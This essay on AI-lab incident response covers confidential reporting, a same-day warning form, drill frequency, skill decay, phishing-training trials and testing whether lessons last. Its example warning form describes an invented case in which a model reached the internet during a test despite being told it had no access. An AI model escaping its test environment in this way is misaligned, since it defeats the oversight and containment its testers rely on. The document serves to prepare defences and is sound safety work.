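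AI labs lack most of the conditions that make confidential incident reporting work in aviation. No single US regulator can promise them leniency, and a promise from a federal agency wouldn't necessarily stop a state from suing. Anonymity is also harder to provide because only a few companies train frontier models, while aviation reports come from a huge number of flights. Even with OpenAI's name removed, readers would soon identify the company from a report about 1,200 cooperating agents. Reports of small near misses would be easier to anonymize, so a confidential system could start with those.

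The nuclear industry also learned from a failure to share a warning. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misunderstood what was happening. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but the warning didn't reach them. In 1979, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

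In 1979, the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It analyzes serious events, sends recommendations to every plant, and then sends teams to check whether the plants have acted on them. These teams include staff from other plants. The Frontier Model Forum has no comparable inspections, so a company can receive a warning and not act on it.

Nuclear operators had strong reasons to accept inspections by their peers. They mostly served separate regions, so they didn't lose customers by admitting problems. They also had a regulator that could shut them down and insurers that cared about their ratings. AI labs compete for the same customers and need no comparable license to operate. They do share the risk that one company's disaster will turn the public against all of them, which was a powerful motive for the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island.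 That risk may not be enough to make labs accept similar inspections while each also hopes to release the next model first.

### A warning that can go out the same day

Labs can improve on this without waiting for a new institution. Lawyers and security staff can approve a short form in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate its wording during an emergency. An invented lab might send this one:

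| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | During an outside company's test, a model reached the internet although we had told it that it had no access. |
| Who should check | Anyone who has used the same tester since January. |
| What to do today | Try to reach the internet from inside each test machine, and pause testing on any machine that succeeds. Search old network logs for outside addresses. |
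| What we don't know | Whether the model realized the systems were real, and whether other models would do the same. |
| What we are withholding | The victim's name, the full records and any unrepaired software flaws. |
| Reply within 48 hours | "Same fault," "tested, no fault," or "does not apply, because…" |

The form requires a check that recipients can run without knowing the cause, so the sender can issue the form before finishing its own investigation. A false alarm means a few hours of paused tests.

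A lab should practice both sending and receiving this warning. In a short drill, a controller can send the form to the lab's public security address on a Saturday and time how long the form takes to reach someone who can pause a test. In July, Anthropic found its first three incidents three days after OpenAI's announcement, and other labs could reasonably aim to be faster.

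## Repeating drills and testing whether the learning has lasted

A lab can fix every fault a drill exposed and still respond badly to an incident a year later. By then, participants may have forgotten what they practiced, some have left, and engineers have probably replaced part of the system.

### How quickly people forget

The best estimates of forgetting come from Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman's 2025 meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay*, which combined 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. People who stopped using a skill lost half of what they had gained from training in about 6.5 months on measures of accuracy, about 13 months on measures of speed, and 11 months on measures that mixed the two.

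The earlier standard reference on skill loss was a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues. According to *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), it found almost no loss within a day of training and a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. But half of its 189 data points covered a week or less. The 1.4 figure, the best known for long-term forgetting, rested on the 2% of data points (about four) that covered more than a year.

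A lab that only times its drills may be slow to notice forgetting, because accuracy seems to fade before speed does. An engineer might still revoke an account within two minutes but choose the wrong one. People can also trade speed for accuracy, so a slower team may be taking more care. Observers should therefore record both speed and accuracy.

The newer meta-analysis covers only skills with a physical component, so its half-lives are a rough guide for a lab, where much of an incident commander's work is deciding and talking. Earlier reviews that Tatel summarizes concluded that people retain practiced procedures better than facts. This suggests that responders will forget a phone number or a reporting deadline sooner than the habit of checking a traffic graph, so such facts are better kept on a card.

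Relearning is usually faster than learning. In one of the earliest experiments, published in 1906, the psychologist Edgar Swift practiced typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained over 11 days. A refresher can therefore be much shorter than the original drill.

### What resuscitation training shows about frequency

Cardiac arrest is a useful comparison for an AI emergency because most people who train for it seldom face it but have to act at once when they do. Researchers can also measure trainees' responses precisely on a mannequin. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a first aid and basic life support test two years after certification.

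Short, frequent practice seems to work better than one long session. *Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training versus annual full-day training* reports a trial that randomly assigned participants to one of those two schedules. After 12 months, the group with short, frequent sessions performed better in a simulated emergency and started resuscitation sooner. Their biggest advantage was in non-technical skills, which is encouraging for labs because coordinating a team is closer to an incident commander's job than performing chest compressions.

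How often people need to practice is less clear. *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between retraining every three months and every six, and suggested that six might be enough. But a difference is still possible, because average scores for compression depth were 83% at three months and 75% at six, with wide, overlapping margins of error.

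*What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of training for children's emergencies, found that even two minutes of practice a month could help people keep their skills. The reviewers couldn't link this directly to patients' outcomes, and they warned that frequent sessions can lead many people to drop out. Another review, *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, also favors spaced practice, but many of its studies followed people only briefly and several had a moderate to high risk of bias.

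A lab can reasonably conclude that one long drill a year is too little. The evidence doesn't establish whether monthly practice is worth the extra effort over quarterly practice.

### How organizations forget

An organization can lose experience even if no individual forgets anything, because people leave. Economists often describe both kinds of loss with a simple equation:

current experience = λ × previous experience + new experience

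Lambda (λ) is the share of old experience that is still useful one period later. If λ is 1, the organization forgets nothing. If it is 0.7 per quarter, about 24% of the original experience is left after a year (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, reached the influential conclusion that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, studied the same wartime shipbuilding industry using better data he compiled from the US National Archives and found much less forgetting, possibly none. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*, forgetting also appeared much less important in aircraft production once economists accounted for shortages of parts and labor. A lab could similarly blame forgetting if its response times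 rise after a reorganization, when the staff may remember the plan but have too few people on call.

Ambulance crews provide better evidence for an emergency roster because researchers can follow each paramedic. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, analyzed about 140,000 ambulance runs for injured patients in Mississippi between 2001 and 2005. They measured performance by the time from the call to the patient's arrival at a hospital. Only about a quarter of the experience a company had at the start of a year was still improving its performance at the end of that year.

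Turnover accounted for roughly twice as much of this loss as fading skills did. From one quarter to the next, a company kept the benefit of about 77% of past experience for paramedics who stayed, but only 37% for those who left.

Losing experience had a fairly small practical effect, however. A paramedic with 50% more experience completed a run about 40 seconds sooner, and the average run took 36 minutes. Paramedics also practice on real patients every week, so their skills may fade more slowly than those of an engineer who has never seen a theft of model weights. The finding about turnover is probably more useful for a lab, because a refresher for veterans doesn't help people who have just joined the roster.

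### Do organizations remember their failures better?

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's study of more than 4,600 rocket launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, suggests that organizations learn more from failure than from success. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they estimated that organizations kept 89% of the knowledge from failures after a year, but only 34% of the knowledge from successes.

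NASA's experience with loose foam makes this plausible. In 2002, a piece of insulation broke off during a launch of the space shuttle Atlantis. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. The next year, the same kind of damage destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven, and investigators recommended 29 changes. Desai advised organizations to study small failures and near misses instead of waiting for a disaster (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

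That advice is sensible, but the statistics behind it are doubtful. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, showed that the usual method can find learning where there is none. The method predicts each launch's result from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. Suppose a company has three successful launches and then a failure. None of these four launches has an earlier failure, and the one that failed necessarily has the most earlier successes. The same pattern occurs in every later run of successes that ends in a failure. The model therefore tends to show that past successes make failure more likely and past failures make it less likely.

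Bennett and Snyder generated 1,000 sets of random results that contained no learning, and the method almost always produced a significant effect. When they applied a better method to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence of learning from failure. They list the rocket study among those that used the flawed method but didn't reanalyze its data. The study could still be right, but its data need reanalysis before anyone plans around the 89% and 34% figures. The awards committee at Strategy Science (2026) argued that, without a correction for the flaw, qualitative studies are more informative than these large-sample studies.

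A lab therefore shouldn't rig its drills to fail in the hope that staff will remember them longer. It should investigate near misses because the next one may be worse, which is reason enough without the 89% figure.

### Forty people on a roster

Suppose an invented lab has 40 people on its emergency roster. Three leave each quarter and three newcomers replace them, which is a turnover of 30% a year. Drills take place on the first day of a quarter, and a random 75% of the roster attends. If *x* is the share of the roster that has already been in a drill, then:

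share after the next drill = *x* + 0.75 × (1 − *x*)

share at the end of that quarter = 0.925 × share after the drill

The 0.925 is there because 37 of the 40 people stay. Starting from zero, this table shows how many members of the current roster have been in at least one drill:

| End of | One drill a year | One drill a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 69% | 69% |
| Second quarter | 64% | 85% |
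| Third quarter | 59% | 89% |
| Fourth quarter | 55% | 90% |

After a year, 22 of the 40 people have drilled under the yearly plan, compared with 36 under the quarterly plan. The difference in recent practice is larger, since nobody has practiced for 12 months under the yearly plan, while 69% have practiced in the past three months under the quarterly plan.

The lab can close much of the gap with less effort by keeping its yearly drill and giving every newcomer a short drill before their first shift. This raises coverage at the end of the year from 55% to about 82%. Newcomers are easy to identify, and they need training on the tools anyway.

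The quarterly figure also depends on different people missing each drill. If the same quarter of the roster is always absent, perhaps because they work nights, coverage stays at 69% however many drills the lab holds. In that case, a make-up drill at 2 a.m. would help more than another on a Tuesday afternoon.

A reasonable starting schedule would be:

- before a newcomer's first shift, a 30-minute drill of their own role
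- every month, a ten-minute test in which on-call staff answer a page and use one emergency control on a dummy account
- every quarter, a two-hour drill of part of the response, on a different shift each time
- every year, a live drill of the whole response that takes six hours including the debrief, with a make-up session within a month for anyone who missed it

Each established member of the roster would spend at most 16 hours a year on this, or two working days. These intervals are a judgment based on weak evidence, and the lab should adjust them. If staff do as well after six months as after three, the lab can drill less often than quarterly. If they have forgotten the main controls after eight weeks, it needs to give the short tests more often.

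### Drills that can't wait for the calendar

Some changes make earlier practice out of date overnight. The lab should test the affected part of the response before relying on it, even if the last full drill was a week ago:

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| A new model generation | Can staff still roll back to the old model? Do the severity rules cover the new model's capabilities? How long would its weights take to copy? |
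| A reorganization | Page every emergency role at night. Does the right person answer, and do their permissions work? |
| A new tool | Carry out the emergency action with the tool, then again with the tool switched off. |
| A serious incident or near miss | Give a similar problem to a team that wasn't involved. |

Most of these tests take less than an hour. A lab that releases several models a year couldn't hold a full live drill for each one, and it doesn't need to when only the rollback procedure has changed.

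Responders can lose skills when a tool takes over part of their work. If an AI agent summarizes every alert for the on-call engineer, for example, the engineer may soon be out of practice at reading raw alerts. The lab won't notice until the agent fails, or until an incident involving the lab's own models gives staff reason not to trust it. The lab should therefore run at least one drill a year without the agent.

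### A warning from phishing tests

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. These exercises are among the most frequently repeated in any workplace, so they provide a rare large test of whether repetition works.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups, and every employee received a fake phishing email in each of eight months in 2023. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page, while anyone who clicked in the control group saw only an error message.

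Training reduced the share of people who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. If everyone received the same email, there would be about 340 fewer clicks, but an attacker may need only one. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference. People who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as people who were more than a year out of date.

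One reason is that few people paid attention. More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. People who finished an interactive lesson had about 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who saw the interactive training but never finished it. They may have been more careful to begin with, though people who finished the static pages showed no such advantage.

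An earlier trial had a worse result. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues followed about 14,000 employees of another organization for 15 months. Half saw a training page if they clicked. In that half, 801 people fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 in the half without training. The same group's next study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), was somewhat more positive. Training given later, when people were less busy, worked as well as training right after a click, but the researchers also saw signs that the practice made some employees overconfident. According to Ho and colleagues, people in that study who received only an email warning of consequences did as well as those who received the training.

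Lab drills differ from phishing training in ways that should help. Everyone takes part, whether or not they make a mistake, and they spend an hour discussing what happened instead of closing a training page. The phishing trials are therefore weak evidence that drills don't work, though they are much stronger evidence that a lab can repeat an exercise for years and believe in it while getting very little from it.

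The hospital's results also show how easily a lab could misread its own scores. The least convincing email, about an Outlook password, fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. If the hospital had sent everyone the vacation email in January and the password email in August, its failure rate would have fallen by 29 percentage points without anyone learning anything. The difficulty of the email mattered far more than the training. Similarly, an AI lab that contains a simulated theft in 50 minutes one year and 30 the next may have run an easier drill the second time.

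### Attendance is not performance

A lab can collect four kinds of evidence about its drills, and the easiest to collect is the least informative.

Attendance records show who had a chance to learn from a drill, but not whether they learned. The review *Hospital nurses’ knowledge of adult cardiopulmonary resuscitation* found that high levels of past training didn't consistently go with adequate knowledge. Attendance is still worth recording because it identifies people who have never been in a drill and so can't have learned from one.

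Satisfaction ratings measure whether people found the drill worthwhile. In several studies that Ho and colleagues cite, employees who agreed to an interview viewed phishing exercises favorably, yet the exercises barely changed what people clicked on. A lab therefore shouldn't treat a score of 4.6 out of 5 as a sign of readiness. It should ask about satisfaction mainly to find out whether staff are getting tired of drills or feel humiliated by them.

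Performance in a drill is much better evidence, but participants know that the drill will end and that nobody will lose a job or a lot of money because of it. They may also have guessed when it would happen.

A lab ultimately cares about how it performs in real incidents. Serious incidents are rare, but the lab can learn from the more common minor ones by applying the same response measures to every real page, small outage and mistaken alert, and comparing the results with those from drills. If engineers escalate within five minutes in drills but take forty minutes on ordinary nights, the drills are measuring how they behave when someone is watching.

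### Testing whether a lesson has lasted

Suppose the invented lab held its theft drill in March and then gave on-call staff the emergency command for disabling accounts. The team used it successfully in a second drill in May. By November, the lab wants to know whether the lesson has lasted. It could run any of these tests without warning:

| Test | Example | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
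| Same team, similar scenario | An employee's account is copying a dummy file at 2 a.m. | People have forgotten the command, or newcomers never learned it |
| Same team, changed scenario | An automated service belonging to a contractor is copying the file | People learned the original story but not when to use the command |
| Different team, similar scenario | The staff of another storage system face the employee's account | The lesson stayed with the people who were in the drill |
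| Old corrective action | An engineer runs the command on a dummy account | The command has stopped working |

The fourth test should come first, because a broken command would spoil the other three. The most efficient next step is to combine the two hard conditions by giving a different team a changed scenario. If that team succeeds, the lab probably doesn't need the easier tests. If it fails, the lab can run them to find out why.

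Six months is a sensible delay before testing, since people may have lost about half of their gain in accuracy by then. The test should come before the next refresher, and only the first attempt should count, because an engineer who gets the command wrong and then right has relearned it during the test. *Procedural skill retention and decay* identifies mixing retention with relearning as a common problem in this research.

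With the turnover in the roster example, the "same team" will have lost about one in seven of its original members after six months. The observers should note who was at the first drill, because a veteran who forgot the command needs a refresher, while a newcomer who never heard of it needs a better introduction.

The lab can avoid mistaking an easier scenario for progress by giving teams the scenarios in different orders, as the hospital's phishing trial did with its emails. Half the teams get scenario A in spring and B in autumn, and the other half get the reverse. If both groups do better on B, it is probably easier, but if both do better in autumn, something has improved. Observers who don't know which teams have had training will score them more fairly.

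Corrective actions need their own retesting schedule, because even one marked "learned" can stop working. A lab with 60 of them could retest 15 each quarter, so that each is tested yearly, and automate the retests of critical ones. Any that fail should return to "open," with the date of the last successful test recorded. The lab can use that date to see how long it may have been exposed and which system changes could be responsible.

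### Why ten teams are too few for a simple comparison

A lab that wants firmer proof that its training works would almost certainly fail to detect a moderate effect if it trained five of its ten teams and compared their scores with those of the other five in one later drill.

Suppose the training really improves performance by half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.5), about what a lab can expect from debriefing. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of teams they need in each group is approximately:

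*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.25 ≈ 63

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The lab would need about 126 teams. With five teams in each group, it would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the effect, and the training would have to improve scores by around two standard deviations to raise that chance to 80%.

A positive result would also exaggerate the benefit. With five teams in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least 1.5 standard deviations, three times the true effect in this example. Counting the 40 individuals instead of the ten teams wouldn't solve this, because people in the same team share a commander, tools and many of the same mistakes.

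Comparing click rates between groups can require thousands of employees. The UC San Diego researchers calculated that they needed 2,095 per group for a 90% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

Repeated measurement helps a great deal. If the lab tests the same teams before and after training, it can compare each team with itself, so a team that was always fast no longer distorts the result. Averaging several drills also reduces the effect of luck. Suppose half of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between teams and half from chance on the day. If each of the ten teams has four drills before training and four after, the typical random variation in a team's improvement is:

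√(2 × 0.5 / 4) = 0.5 standard deviations

That is as large as the improvement the lab hopes to find. With ten teams, the lab would need 80 drills to have about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That many is impractical for day-long live drills but feasible for ten-minute tests of the pager and one emergency control.

A simple before-and-after comparison can credit the training with improvements that have other causes. If the lab installs a better alert system halfway through, every team will improve regardless of the training. Teams also get practice from taking the eight tests. To separate these effects from those of the training, the lab can stagger the training, with two teams starting each month in random order while all ten keep taking the tests. A better alert system or more practice would help trained and untrained teams alike, so the lab can look for an extra improvement that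 begins when each team is trained. It will need somewhat more than 80 tests because it also has to estimate the general trend.

Staggering also helps measure forgetting. After five months, some teams will have trained a week earlier and others four months earlier, so the lab can give them all the same test on the same night. The UC San Diego researchers used this kind of variation to study the annual course, which employees took on different dates because they had joined the hospital at different times.

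The results will still apply mainly to the small skills that the short tests measure. Eighty successful pager tests can't show that an executive will agree to withdraw a profitable model. The lab's only evidence about decisions like that comes from a handful of large drills and real incidents, and it should describe each one in detail instead of averaging them.

A lab doesn't need statistics to act on a specific fault. If the on-call engineer runs the emergency command in November and the account stays open, that one test is enough reason to act.
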